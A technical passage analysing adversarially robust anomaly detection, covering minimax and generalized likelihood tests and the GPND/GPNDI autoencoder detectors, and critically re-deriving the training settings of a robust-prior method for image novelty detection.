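Bhagoji and colleagues proved that no nonlinear test does better than the soft-threshold test. The attacker can shift each class towards the other by min(|μ_i|, ε) in every coordinate, which produces the least favourable pair, two Gaussians with means g_ε(μ) and −g_ε(μ). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between these two has error probability Q(‖g_ε(μ)‖), the same rate that the soft-threshold test achieves.

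Suppose one coordinate of μ is 2, a hundred others are 0.3, and ε = 0.4. The squared length of μ is 4 + 100 × 0.09 = 13, so the ordinary test has an error rate of Q(3.61), or about 0.016%, on clean inputs. The attack lowers the strong coordinate from 2 to 1.6 and each weak one from 0.3 to −0.1. On average, the strong coordinate then contributes 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 to μᵀX, and the weak ones contribute 100 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = −3. Their sum is 0.2, and dividing it by ‖μ‖ = 3.61 gives an error rate of Q(0.055), or 48%.

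The minimax test drops all hundred weak coordinates, because 0.3 is less than 0.4, and uses only the sign of the strong one. Its error rate is Q(2) = 2.3% on clean inputs and Q(1.6) = 5.5% under attack. Protecting against the worst attack makes errors on clean inputs nearly 150 times as common.

This trade-off comes from a mismatch between the shape of the budget and the shape of the noise. Bhagoji and colleagues show that if the two shapes match, such as a limit on Euclidean length with equal noise in all directions, the same test is best at every budget. An attack still raises its error rate, but defending against the attack doesn't increase errors on clean inputs. With a limit on each coordinate, even a small budget can let the attacker erase many weak signals that are useful together.

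### Estimating the perturbation

The minimax test always assumes the worst attack. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) instead estimates the perturbation from the input. For each hypothesis, the test finds the allowed perturbation that makes the input most likely, then picks the hypothesis with the higher resulting likelihood.

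With Gaussian noise this is easy to compute. If the hypothesis says that the mean is m, the best explanation of X attributes as much as possible of X − m to the attacker, up to ε in each coordinate. What remains is the soft threshold of the difference, and the cost of the hypothesis is

C(m) = ‖g_ε(X − m)‖²

The generalized test chooses whichever of μ and −μ gives the smaller loss. The minimax test applies the soft threshold to the known signal μ, so it discards coordinates where the signal is weak, whatever the input is. The generalized test applies the threshold to the observed differences, so it can still use a weak coordinate when the attacker perturbs the input less than allowed.

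Puranik and colleagues prove that the same full-strength attack is worst for the ordinary, minimax and generalized tests. They show that under this attack the generalized test approaches minimax performance when the signal is strong relative to the noise. Under weaker attacks it can do better than the minimax test, especially if many coordinates of μ lie between the actual attack strength and the budget. In one of their simulations, the budget is 1, the noise has variance 1, and μ has two coordinates of 1.1 and eighteen of 0.9. The minimax test uses only the two larger coordinates and errs on about 6% of clean inputs, compared with 0.002% for the ordinary test. The generalized test did better than the minimax test under weaker attacks.

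The table applies all three tests to the example with one coordinate at 2 and a hundred at 0.3. The tests are designed for ε = 0.4, but the attacker may use less. The generalized test's figures are approximate because they treat the combined contribution of the hundred weak coordinates as normally distributed.

| Test | Clean | Attack of 0.2 | Attack of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.016% | 3.4% | 48% |
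| Minimax | 2.3% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Generalized | 0.02% | 3.1% | 42% |

The generalized test is almost as good as the ordinary one on clean inputs and slightly better than both other tests when the attack is at half strength. At full strength it is hardly better than no defence, because the hundred weak coordinates still contribute to its test statistic and, on average, favour the wrong hypothesis. This stops mattering when there is less noise. If the standard deviation of the noise were 0.1 instead of 1, the generalized test would almost never err under the full attack, while the ordinary test would still err 29% of the time. The result that the two robust tests perform alike therefore applies to strong signals, and it does not make the generalized test a safe default.

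### When only one density is known

An anomaly detector has a learned density for inliers but usually none for outliers. Bounded perturbations can still erase weak evidence, no matter how many sources it comes from. The low-variance directions of an image density provide this kind of evidence.

The generalized test can be adapted to one density by giving outliers a constant density. A perturbation does not change a constant, so only the inlier side benefits from the maximisation, and the rule becomes: accept x if

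max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of p(x − e) ≥ γ

No attack within the budget can now cause the rejection of an inlier that the old detector would accept when clean, because the maximum includes the original input. But the new detector also accepts any input within ε of the old acceptance region, so an attacker can get an outlier accepted from as far as 2ε outside that region. A test between two known hypotheses allows for the same perturbations under both, and the two allowances work against each other, but this detector allows for perturbations only under the inlier hypothesis.

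For a spherical Gaussian, this rule only loosens the threshold. If the old detector accepts inputs up to a distance of 1.1 from the mean and the Euclidean budget is 0.3, the new one accepts them up to 1.4, and an attacker can move outliers from as far as 1.7 into the accepted region. When the variances differ, the shape of the region changes too. The same budget covers a deviation of three standard deviations along an axis with standard deviation 0.1, but only 0.3 standard deviations along an axis with standard deviation 1. The rule therefore largely ignores the narrow directions, much as the minimax test ignores weak coordinates.

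If the maximum is replaced by a minimum, no attack can get an outlier accepted that the old detector would reject when clean, but the detector raises more false alarms. The choice between missed outliers and false alarms depends on how many outliers lie close to the inliers, so it can't be made from the inlier density alone.

The minimax guarantees carry over even less well to anomaly detection. Proofs based on least favourable pairs need two separate sets of distributions. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) explains that these proofs do not apply when the alternatives surround the null hypothesis. In anomaly detection, the alternative is "anything that is not normal", which surrounds the normal data. The guarantees for the Gaussian example also assume that μ and the noise are known exactly, but a detector has to learn its density and may be wrong in the sparse regions where the threshold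 lies.

A few known outliers make the problem easier. Xie, Liang and Veeravalli (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, study a stream of observations whose distribution changes at an unknown time. They know the density q before the change but have only a small sample ω₁, …, ω_n from after it. Among all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of that sample, the one hardest to tell from q has the density

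p*(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(−C(x)), where C(x) = min over i of (λ · dist(x, ω_i)^s − u_i)

Here s is the order of the Wasserstein distance, and λ and the u_i come from an optimisation. The density q cancels in the ratio p*(x)/q(x), apart from its influence on these constants, leaving a score based on how close x lies to the known outliers. In a test with Gaussian data, this method outperformed one that fitted a Gaussian to the same sample when the radius was well chosen.

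Their result is about detecting a change from many observations, not judging a single perturbed input, but it shows how strongly even a small sample of outliers affects the best test. Almohsen and colleagues have no such sample for training the robust prior, so they use synthetic outliers.

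## The likelihood model for which the robust prior was designed

To generate synthetic outliers, a detector needs an estimate of where the inliers end. The robust prior of Almohsen and colleagues gets this estimate from an autoencoder-based model that scores an image largely by its distance from a learned surface. *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first version, GPND. *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Isometric Adversarial Autoencoders* (Almohsen, Keaton and colleagues, 2022) introduced GPNDI, a version whose decoder preserves distances.

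### Position on the manifold and distance from it

Both versions assume that a normal image arises as

x = f(z) + noise

where z is a vector of n latent variables and f is the decoder. An image with m pixels is a point in m-dimensional space. As z varies, f(z) traces out a curved n-dimensional surface in that space, called the manifold. If the inliers are handwritten 7s, moving along the manifold might change the slant of the 7 or the thickness of its stroke, while noise moves the image off the manifold.

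The detector scores a new image x in three steps:

1. The encoder g computes z = g(x), which should be the latent vector of the manifold point closest to x.
2. The decoder computes that point, f(z), and the detector measures the remaining distance r = ‖x − f(z)‖.
3. The detector multiplies a density for the position on the manifold by a density for the remainder x − f(z), and compares the product with the threshold γ.

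Multiplying the two densities is correct only if position and remainder are statistically independent. Pidhorskyi and colleagues justify the independence by assuming that noise mostly moves an image perpendicular to the manifold and does not depend on which manifold point the image came from. *Machine Learning* describes related models without a noise term, which are autoencoders with a flow over the latent variables. These models give a density for the projected point and can separately flag data that lie off the manifold, whereas GPND combines both kinds of evidence in one number.

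For the position, the detector encodes all the training images and fits a generalized Gaussian to their latent vectors. For a single latent variable with centre μ, this density is proportional to

exp(−|(z − μ)/α|^β)

where α sets the width and β the shape. A β of 2 gives a normal distribution, and smaller values give a sharper peak and heavier tails. If the latent variables are independent, as GPND's training encourages, their joint density p_Z(z) is the product of the individual ones.

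For the remainder, the model assumes that noise of a given size is equally likely in every direction perpendicular to the manifold. Only the distance r then needs fitting, so the detector computes r for every training image and makes a histogram, which estimates the density of distances p_r(r). All remainders of length r lie on a sphere, so dividing by the sphere's surface area turns the density of distances into a density in space:

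p_⊥(x − f(z)) = p_r(r) × Γ((m−n)/2) / (2π^((m−n)/2) · r^(m−n−1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When m − n = 3, the area is the familiar 4πr². The 2018 paper prints the exponent as m − n, and the 2022 paper corrects it to m − n − 1.

### An exponent of 767

A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so with 16 latent variables the exponent is 784 − 16 − 1 = 767. The log-likelihood therefore contains the term −767 log r. The training settings that Almohsen and colleagues chose for MNIST in 2023 imply that an image reaches the threshold at an average distance of about 4.8. Moving it from there to 5.3 lowers this geometric term by

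767 × log(5.3/4.8) ≈ 76 nats

which divides the density by about 10³³. The architecture diagram in Pidhorskyi and colleagues shows 32 × 32 inputs, for which the exponent would be 1,007.

The histogram term also changes with r. If the noise were Gaussian with the same variance σ² in all 768 perpendicular directions, p_r(r) would contain a factor r^767 that cancels the geometric term, leaving only −r²/(2σ²) and a constant. But nearly all inliers would then have almost the same distance. If the typical distance were 4, about 95% of them would be within 0.2 of it. Reconstruction errors normally vary more than this, because some digits are harder to reconstruct than others.

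The histogram of a real training set can offset only a small part of the geometric term. MNIST provides about 4,200 training images per digit, so the heights of two non-empty bins of equal width differ by at most a factor of about 4,200, or 8.3 nats in log density. An empty bin gives a density of zero, so an implementation has to smooth the histogram or set a minimum density.

The latent density has even less influence. If the 16 latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, log p_Z(z) has a standard deviation of 2.8 nats among inliers. At a distance of 4.8, a change of 0.018 in r shifts the geometric term by the same amount. The released GPND code may reduce this imbalance. Its documentation lists a "multiplier for power correction" with a default of 0.2. If that multiplies the exponent, which seems likely from its name, the drop of 76 nats becomes about 15.

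A large exponent does not by itself make the detector easy to attack. If the score depends almost entirely on r, an inlier at distance 3 must move about 1.8 further out to reach the threshold at 4.8, whether the exponent is 767 or 153. The exponent changes the size of the likelihoods and the balance between the two factors. The budget an attacker needs depends on how far the inliers lie from the threshold in pixel space, and on whether the encoder measures that distance correctly.

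### How a distance-preserving decoder removes the Jacobian

Like the simple density of a flow, p_Z(z) needs a correction for how much the decoder stretches or squeezes space. But the decoder's Jacobian J, its matrix of partial derivatives, has 784 rows and only 16 columns, so it has no determinant. As *NAE* (2026) explains, the correction for such a model uses the Gram matrix JᵀJ instead:

log density on the manifold = log p_Z(z) − ½ log det(JᵀJ)

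GPND computes the same correction from the singular values s₁, …, s₁₆ of J, which measure how much the decoder stretches space along 16 perpendicular latent directions. The last term is the sum of their logarithms. Pidhorskyi and colleagues also tried scoring MNIST images by position alone, and found the correction essential in that case.

The correction is slow to compute because J differs for every input. On 2018 hardware, computing J numerically took 20.4 milliseconds for a single image, or 0.55 milliseconds per image in a batch of 512, and the singular value decomposition took another 4 milliseconds. Almohsen, Keaton and colleagues add that the Jacobian introduces significant noise into the estimated probability.

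GPNDI instead trains the decoder to be an isometry, a map that preserves lengths and angles. Then JᵀJ is the identity matrix, so all the singular values are 1 and the correction is log 1 = 0. The density on the manifold is therefore p_Z(z).

GPND also used the Jacobian to find the directions perpendicular to the manifold and measured the remainder along them. If f(z) is the closest point on the manifold to x, then x − f(z) is already perpendicular to the manifold, and its length is the distance. The Jacobian can therefore be removed from this step only if the encoder finds the closest point.

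### Training the encoder and decoder

GPNDI adds two penalties to the training objective, both from Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman (2020), in *Isometric Autoencoders*. Let u be a random direction of length 1 in latent space, and let J_f and J_g be the Jacobians of the decoder and the encoder. The isometry penalty is

L_iso = E( (‖J_f(z) u‖ − 1)² )

where E is the average over samples. The vector J_f(z)u gives the rate at which the decoded image moves as z moves in the direction u. The penalty is zero when this rate is always 1. The pseudo-inverse penalty applies the same idea to the encoder:

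L_piso = E( (‖uᵀ J_g(x)‖ − 1)² )

It is meant to make the encoder project each image perpendicularly onto the manifold before computing its latent vector. To see why this can work, start at a point on the manifold and move z a tiny step in the direction u. The decoded image moves by the same length, and an encoder that inverts the decoder must recover the full step. The encoder's gradient for this latent direction has length 1, so the encoder can recover the full step only if the gradient points exactly along the image's movement. Because this holds for every u, a small change to the image perpendicular to the manifold is perpendicular to all these gradients and leaves z unchanged.

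This argument also requires the encoder to invert the decoder on the manifold, which low reconstruction error encourages. Gropp and colleagues estimate both penalties with a random u at each training step and use automatic differentiation to avoid computing full Jacobians. They draw x from the training images and z from a uniform or Gaussian distribution fitted to the training images' latent vectors.

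In tests on curved surfaces in three-dimensional space, Gropp and colleagues measured how much the decoder stretched the edges of a grid. After rescaling to an average of 1, the stretch factors had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 1.29 to 1.85 for a plain autoencoder. The highest value came from part of a sphere, which cannot be flattened without distortion. They also found that without the pseudo-inverse penalty, the learned surface had extra parts away from the data.

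Two discriminators, networks that learn to tell real samples from fake ones, shape the autoencoder further:

- The latent discriminator compares encoded training images with samples from a standard normal distribution. The encoder learns to make them indistinguishable, so that the latent vectors have a simple distribution.
- The image discriminator compares real images with images decoded from random latent vectors. The decoder learns to make its images look real, which counteracts the blurring that reconstruction losses tend to cause.

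The remaining part is a cross-entropy reconstruction loss, which compares each training image with its reconstruction. The full objective is

L = L_latent + L_image + λ (L_reconstruction + 0.01 × (L_iso + L_piso))

where λ is 2.5 for MNIST and 10 for the CIFAR collections. The discriminators maximise their own terms while the encoder and decoder minimise the objective, in alternating updates.

Pidhorskyi and colleagues tested the image discriminator on MNIST with 50% outliers. Without it, GPND's F1 score fell from 0.939 to 0.902. Thresholding the reconstruction error of a plain autoencoder gave 0.756.

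The isometry penalty and the latent discriminator can conflict. Gropp and colleagues show that all isometric decoders of the same manifold differ only by a rigid motion. The data therefore determine the shape of the latent distribution, which need not be normal. If 7s vary three times as much in slant as in thickness, an isometric decoder must preserve that ratio, while the latent discriminator pushes towards equal variation. Fitting p_Z after training allows for whatever compromise results.

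### GPNDI's gain over GPND

The table gives F1 scores on MNIST, averaged over five splits of the data, with each digit in turn as the inlier class.

| Share of outliers | GPND | GPNDI without the two penalties | GPNDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| 20% | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.976 |
| 30% | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.968 |
| 40% | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| 50% | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.953 |

GPNDI improves F1 over GPND by 0.001 to 0.014, and the gain grows with the share of outliers. AUROC rises from about 0.980 to 0.988. Removing the penalties lowers F1 by 0.004 to 0.043, mostly to below GPND's level. This drop would be expected if the decoder stretches space again and the test no longer corrects for it. However, the ablation results are noisy, with F1 rising from 0.940 to 0.954 between 30% and 40% outliers while it falls for GPND and GPNDI. The ablation also removes both penalties together,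 so their separate effects on detection are unknown.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, the gains are similar, at 0.004 to 0.013. That range excludes the 2022 figure of 0.974 for 20% outliers, which is probably a misprint, since Almohsen and colleagues give 0.953 for the same model in 2023.

Results on colour images are less consistent. On Coil-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from many angles, GPNDI has a higher AUROC than GPND in all three tests. But its F1 score is lower with one inlier object (0.894 against 0.979) and with four (0.953 against 0.960), and higher only with seven. AUROC rises from 0.358 to 0.960 with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and cropped LSUN scenes as the outliers, but falls from 0.983 to 0.880 with CIFAR-100 and resized LSUN scenes. The evidence that GPNDI detects anomalies better is therefore good on the two simplest datasets and mixed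 on the others, though it saves computation on all of them.

### Where the approximations break down

An imperfect isometry affects the likelihood far less than an imperfect projection does. If the decoder stretched all 16 latent directions by 5%, omitting the Jacobian would shift the log-likelihood by 16 × log 1.05, or 0.8 nats. If the encoder overestimated the distance by 5%, the geometric term would shift by 767 × log 1.05, or 37 nats.

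Finding the closest manifold point exactly requires a search over z for each image. Schuster and Krogh (2021), in *A manifold learning perspective on representation learning*, point out that an encoder can at best match a perfect search. They expect it to work reasonably near the training data but to give arbitrary results for outliers, with reconstructions far from the true projection. This can help detect unperturbed outliers, since a larger measured distance lowers the likelihood. It is a weakness under attack, because an attacker can exploit the encoder's errors instead of changing the true distance.

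The pseudo-inverse penalty cannot fully solve this. The penalty is justified on the manifold, but training applies it at the images, which lie some distance away. If the manifold is curved, even a perfect projection violates the penalty's condition there. If the manifold is a circle of radius 10 and an image lies 4.8 outside it, moving the image one unit parallel to the circle moves its projection by only 10/14.8, or 0.68. Some points have no unique projection. *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) gives the example of the centre of a sphere, which is equally far from every point on the sphere. Near such a point, a tiny perturbation can move the correct z to the opposite side of the manifold.

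A second problem is that the manifold can extend far beyond the data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that a linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some points arbitrarily far from every training example. Its manifold is an infinite plane, and every point on the plane has a distance of zero. They also observe similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders.

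GPNDI uses the latent density to catch such points, but the distance term can outweigh it. Under a standard normal distribution, a latent vector 20 units from the centre has a log density 200 nats below the peak. Reducing the distance from 4.8 to 3.7 raises the geometric term by as much. At a distance of zero, the geometric term is infinite, so the score depends on how the implementation treats the first bin of the histogram.

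The position z and the distance r are probably not independent in a trained network either. An autoencoder usually reconstructs common writing styles better than rare ones, so r tends to be larger for some values of z than for others. GPNDI uses a single histogram of r for all values of z, so it may reject an unusual but genuine 7 and accept a flawed 7 in a common style, whose distance is large for that style but ordinary overall.

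Finally, noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Reconstruction errors on handwritten digits concentrate around the strokes, while the corners of the image are almost always black. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a 7 lies at distance 3 from the manifold. A white 3 × 3 square in a black corner adds a perpendicular change of length 3 and raises the distance to √18, or about 4.2. If the encoder's output stays the same, the image is still within the threshold distance of 4.8, although no normal 7 has such a square.

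The same simplification, treating all perpendicular directions alike, helps under attack. A density that modelled the corners accurately would have a very small variance there, and small variances made the Gaussian and the flows so fragile. GPNDI avoids this source of fragility but loses some ability to recognise anomalies. The simplification also makes it easy to guess the worst perturbation, which moves an inlier straight away from the manifold and an outlier straight towards it.

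## The robust prior and its training procedure

A threshold test withstands every allowed perturbation if the worst change to an inlier leaves it at or above γ and the worst change to an outlier leaves it below γ:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of p(x + δ) ≥ γ, for every inlier x

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of p(x + δ) < γ, for every outlier x

Gradient descent can't work with conditions that are simply met or not met, so Almohsen and colleagues turn them into margins. An inlier's margin is its lowest likelihood within the budget minus γ, and an outlier's margin is γ minus its highest likelihood within the budget. Training should maximise the sum of the two average margins:

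E_in( min p(x + δ) − γ ) + E_out( γ − max p(x + δ) )

Here E_in is the average over inliers and E_out the average over outliers.

### How the threshold cancels

The first average contains −γ and the second contains +γ, so the threshold drops out. What remains is A − B, where

A = E_in( min p(x + δ) ) and B = E_out( max p(x + δ) )

Without γ, the objective does not depend on which side of the threshold an image falls. Suppose γ is 1 and one model gives two inliers worst-case likelihoods of 2 and 2, while another gives them 9 and 0.5. The second model has the higher average, 4.75 against 2, even though an attacker can get one of its inliers rejected. Capping every margin at zero would avoid this, because a large surplus on one image could not offset a failure on another, but Almohsen and colleagues do not cap the margins.

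Almohsen and colleagues then replace the difference with a ratio, B/A, which training should minimise. This ratio is the general form of the robust prior, before any choice of model. Similar penalties already existed for classifiers, but they knew of none used for unsupervised anomaly detection.

The difference A − B and the ratio B/A both show whether perturbed inliers are on average likelier than perturbed outliers, since A − B is positive exactly when B/A is below 1. But they can rank two models differently. For example, if one model has A = 10 and B = 4 and another has A = 2 and B = 0.2, the first has the larger difference (6 against 1.8), but the second has the lower, and therefore better, ratio (0.1 against 0.4).

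An advantage of the ratio is that rescaling the density doesn't change it. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every density over 784 pixels shrinks by a factor of 255^784. The difference shrinks by the same factor, so the penalty would need a completely different weight, but the ratio stays the same. This also matters in practice because the likelihoods can be too large to store. With the full exponent of 767, GPNDI's likelihood for an MNIST image is around 10^100 at distance 4.8 from the manifold and around 10^331 at distance 2.4, which exceeds the range of the standard 64-bit number format. A program can avoid this by working with logarithms and subtracting the same constant from all of them, since the constant cancels in the ratio.

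### Raw densities and their averages

Both A and B are averages of raw densities, not of logarithms, and a few images can dominate such averages. Take two images at distances 3.0 and 3.1 from the manifold. The geometric term makes the closer one

(3.1/3.0)^767 ≈ 80 billion

times as likely, so the average of the two densities is half the density of the closer image and practically independent of the other.

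This is reasonable for outliers, because the outlier nearest the manifold is the most likely to pass as normal, so B behaves much like a worst case. But it is the wrong emphasis for inliers. A depends almost entirely on the safest inliers and hardly at all on those about to cross the threshold, so training can lower the ratio by making the safest inliers even more likely while leaving the vulnerable ones unchanged.

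An average of logarithms treats the inliers more evenly. The penalty would be

E_out( log max p(x + δ) ) − E_in( log min p(x + δ) )

Rescaling the density adds the same constant to both terms, so it doesn't affect this version either. A 1% increase in distance now lowers every inlier's log-density by 7.6 nats, whatever its original distance. With the logarithm, however, training can keep improving the outlier average by making already very unlikely outliers even less likely. Minimising the product of the average of p over the outliers and the average of 1/p over the inliers would concentrate training on the most likely outliers and the least likely inliers.

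### The worst perturbation without a search

Each evaluation of the ratio requires a minimum over perturbations for every inlier and a maximum for every outlier. PGD could approximate them, but its extra passes through the networks would slow training down. Almohsen and colleagues use the geometry of GPNDI instead. Let 1_x be the vector of length 1 that points from the manifold to the image:

1_x = (x − f(z)) / ‖x − f(z)‖

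They then assume that

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of p(x + δ) ≈ p(x + ε1_x)

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of p(x + δ) ≈ p(x − ε1_x)

These are the straight pushes away from the manifold and towards it, and neither needs a gradient.

For the distance part of the likelihood, this is exact under fairly mild conditions. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length ε can't change the distance to the manifold by more than ε, and a push straight away from f(z) achieves the full change as long as f(z) remains the closest point on the manifold. Gropp and colleagues use a closely related fact to derive their penalties. The gradient of half the squared distance is the vector from the projection to the image, so 1_x is the direction in which the distance grows fastest. The likelihood must also fall as the distance grows, which GPNDI's geometric term practically guarantees except where the histogram of distances has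 gaps.

In an ideal model, an attacker gains little by using part of the budget to move along the manifold, towards latent vectors with a lower density. Suppose the manifold is flat, the 16 latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, and an inlier lies 2.4 from the manifold with a latent vector of typical length 4. With a budget of 2.4, a push directly away from the manifold lowers the log-likelihood by 767 × log 2, or 532 nats. The best slanted push moves the inlier only 0.06 along the manifold and lowers the log-likelihood by another 0.12 nats.

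Curvature can cause larger errors. Suppose the manifold is a circle of radius 5 in three-dimensional space, and an inlier lies in the plane of the circle, 3 from the circle and 2 from the centre. A straight push of 2.4 away from the nearest point on the circle overshoots the centre by 0.4. The opposite side of the circle is then closer, so the distance to the circle is 4.6 instead of 3 + 2.4 = 5.4. A push of the same length that ends directly above the centre reaches a distance of about 5.2. If the threshold distance is 4.8, only the second push succeeds.

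Encoder errors are more serious because the detector measures the distance to f(g(x)) rather than to the closest point on the manifold. Since f(g(x)) always lies on the manifold, the measured distance can be too large but never too small. If a small perturbation makes the encoder map an inlier to a remote part of the manifold, the inlier's measured distance can increase by far more than the budget ε.

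An attack can't reduce an outlier's measured distance below its original true distance minus ε, but it can reduce the measured distance by more than ε if that distance was an overestimate. Suppose ε is 2.4 and an outlier's true distance is 5, but the encoder returns a manifold point 8 away. The closed-form attack moves the image 2.4 towards that point. If the encoder's output stays the same, the measured distance falls to 5.6, and a detector with a threshold distance of 4.8 still rejects the image. Moving the image towards the true closest point instead can reduce the measured distance to 2.6, provided the encoder then returns that point.

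The formulas also depend on the norm. Almohsen and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and a budget of 2.4 lets an attacker change every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.086, or switch five pixels completely between black and white. If the limit applied to each pixel separately, an attacker would increase the distance most by changing every pixel by the full ε, with the signs of 1_x, rather than by moving along 1_x.

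### Synthetic inliers and outliers

Almohsen and colleagues make both kinds of synthetic image from the training images. They take an image's projection f(z), keep the direction 1_x of its reconstruction error, and place a new image at a distance ν of their choosing:

x′ = f(z) ± ν1_x

If ν is larger than the original distance, x′ is the same 7 with its reconstruction error exaggerated. The minus sign reverses the error, so a pixel that was brighter than its reconstruction becomes darker than it. Almohsen and colleagues include the minus sign because inliers and outliers can lie on both sides of the manifold. However, the perpendicular space has 768 dimensions, and each training image provides samples along only one line in it.

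Whether x′ counts as an inlier depends on the boundary distance ν0, at which the likelihood equals the threshold. For each training image, ν0 solves

p_Z(z) × Γ((m−n)/2) / (2π^((m−n)/2) · ν0^(m−n−1)) × p_r(ν0) = γ

Only ν0 is unknown here, so a numerical solver can find it quickly, although a histogram with steps or gaps may need smoothing to give a unique solution. Because the latent density affects the likelihood so little, ν0 is almost the same for all images of a class, and the accepted region is a tube of nearly constant width around the manifold.

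The two conditions at the start referred to real inliers and outliers, but the objective uses synthetic images labelled by the existing GPNDI model, which classifies everything inside its own boundary as normal. The robust prior can therefore encourage a wider margin around that boundary, but it can't show whether the boundary is in the right place. On MNIST, evidence about this comes indirectly from the real outliers in the validation set, which is used to choose γ.

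Almohsen and colleagues draw the distances of synthetic inliers uniformly between 0 and ν0. For synthetic outliers, they add to ν0 a random amount from an exponential distribution, E(λ), whose density λe^(−λν) is highest at zero. After the closed-form perturbations, the robust prior becomes

L_r = E( p(f(z) ± (ν0 + ν − ε)1_x), with ν from E(λ) ) / E( p(f(z) ± (ν + ε)1_x), with ν uniform on [0, ν0) )

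where both averages also run over the training images.

### Algorithm 1

The training procedure starts from a finished GPNDI model and a threshold γ. It then repeats these steps for each minibatch of training images:

1. Encode each image and solve the boundary equation for its ν0.
2. Draw a distance ν uniformly from [0, ν0), and create a perturbed inlier at distance ν + ε, on a randomly chosen side of the manifold.
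3. Draw ν from the exponential distribution, and create a perturbed outlier at distance ν0 + ν − ε, again on a random side.
4. Update the networks one after another.

The updates follow the same order as in the original GPNDI training, but the perturbed inliers replace the training images, and the last update includes the robust prior. Almohsen and colleagues assign the batches as follows.

| Networks updated | Loss | Synthetic batch |
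|---|---|---|
| Image discriminator | Maximise L_image | Inliers |
| Decoder | Minimise L_image | Inliers |
| Latent discriminator | Maximise L_latent | Inliers |
| Encoder and decoder | Minimise reconstruction, isometry and pseudo-inverse losses, and L_latent | Inliers |
| Encoder and decoder (same update) | Minimise L_r | Inliers and outliers |

The training procedure therefore changes more than the prior. The image discriminator receives perturbed inliers as its examples of real images, so the decoder learns to imitate digits with exaggerated reconstruction errors. The reconstruction loss also compares each reconstruction with the perturbed inlier, so the procedure, taken literally, trains the autoencoder to reproduce the perturbation along with the digit. Almohsen and colleagues do not mention using the clean image as the target instead, which would turn the network into a denoiser.

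The formula for L_r also does not specify how to compute the likelihood of a synthetic image. For the penalty to train the encoder and decoder to measure distance more robustly, the program has to pass the synthetic image through them again and measure the new reconstruction error. If it instead inserted the distance that the algorithm had chosen for the image, the geometric term would not depend on the encoder or decoder, and the penalty could not train them to do this. Algorithm 1 creates actual images, which suggests that the second pass is intended.

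Algorithm 1 sets γ once, before the loop. It lists no step for refitting the latent density or the histogram of distances, so both still reflect the networks as they were at the end of GPNDI training. If the extra training makes reconstructions better or worse, the boundary equation uses outdated densities.

The settings are the same for all datasets unless noted:

- The robust prior has a weight of 0.001 in the loss of the encoder and decoder.
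- The exponential distribution has a "rate parameter" of 5.0.
- The budget ε is half of ν0, averaged over the inlier training samples. This gives 2.4 for MNIST and 3.0 for Fashion-MNIST, after a further average over all choices of the inlier class.
- Training continues for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) with batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.0002, or 0.0003 for Coil-100.

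In the original GPNDI experiments, Almohsen and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and used a learning rate of 0.00001 on Fashion-MNIST. If the GPNDI stage of RLND kept that setting, the 30 extra epochs ran at twenty times the earlier rate. Isolating the effect of the robust prior would require continuing GPNDI for 30 epochs at the new rate without the robust prior, but the paper does not report this control.

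### Checking the published settings

Almohsen and colleagues justify their choice of ε with the example of an image halfway between the manifold and the boundary, which can move outwards by ν0/2 and only just reach the boundary. But the algorithm draws inliers uniformly from distances up to ν0, so half of them start further out than ν0/2, and the perturbation carries them across the boundary.

On MNIST, ε = 2.4 implies a boundary ν0 of about 4.8. The synthetic inliers start at distances between 0 and 4.8, and the perturbation moves them outwards by 2.4, to between 2.4 and 7.2, with an average of 4.8. The synthetic outliers start on average at 5.0, because an exponential distribution with a rate of 5 has a mean of 0.2, which is added to the boundary. The perturbation moves them inwards by 2.4, to an average of 2.6, so they end up closer to the manifold on average than the synthetic inliers.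 On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding averages are 6.0 for inliers and 3.2 for outliers.

These distances follow from the stated settings, but the paper does not discuss them. One possible explanation is that 5 was the mean of the exponential distribution, not its rate. The two are easy to confuse in code because NumPy's random number generator takes the mean, while PyTorch's takes the rate. The table compares both readings, assuming ν0 is exactly 4.8 for every image. The AUROC is for the synthetic images after perturbation, with distance as the anomaly score.

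| | Rate 5 | Mean 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of perturbed inliers | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Average distance of outliers before perturbation | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Average distance of perturbed outliers | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Share of perturbed outliers inside the boundary | over 99.9% | 38% |
| AUROC | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Approximate value of L_r | 24 | 0.96 |

A mean of 5 restores the right order on average, though 38% of the outliers still fall inside the boundary. It helps the robust prior much less, because raw densities give nearly all the weight to the closest images. Whether 5 is the rate or the mean, perturbed inliers and perturbed outliers both start at a distance of 2.4, so the value of L_r depends on how many of each lie just beyond it. There are about 0.208 inliers per unit of distance, compared with 5 outliers if 5 is the rate and 0.2 if it is the mean. The ratios of outliers to inliers are therefore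 24 and 0.96. An average of logarithms would distinguish the two readings far more clearly. In the geometric term, perturbed outliers would score about 440 nats higher than perturbed inliers with a rate of 5, and about 230 nats lower with a mean of 5.

The closest images also dominate the average over inliers. Half of that average comes from the one in 2,200 inliers that lie within about 0.002 of the minimum distance. A batch of 128 usually contains none of these, so its average depends on whichever of its inliers is closest.

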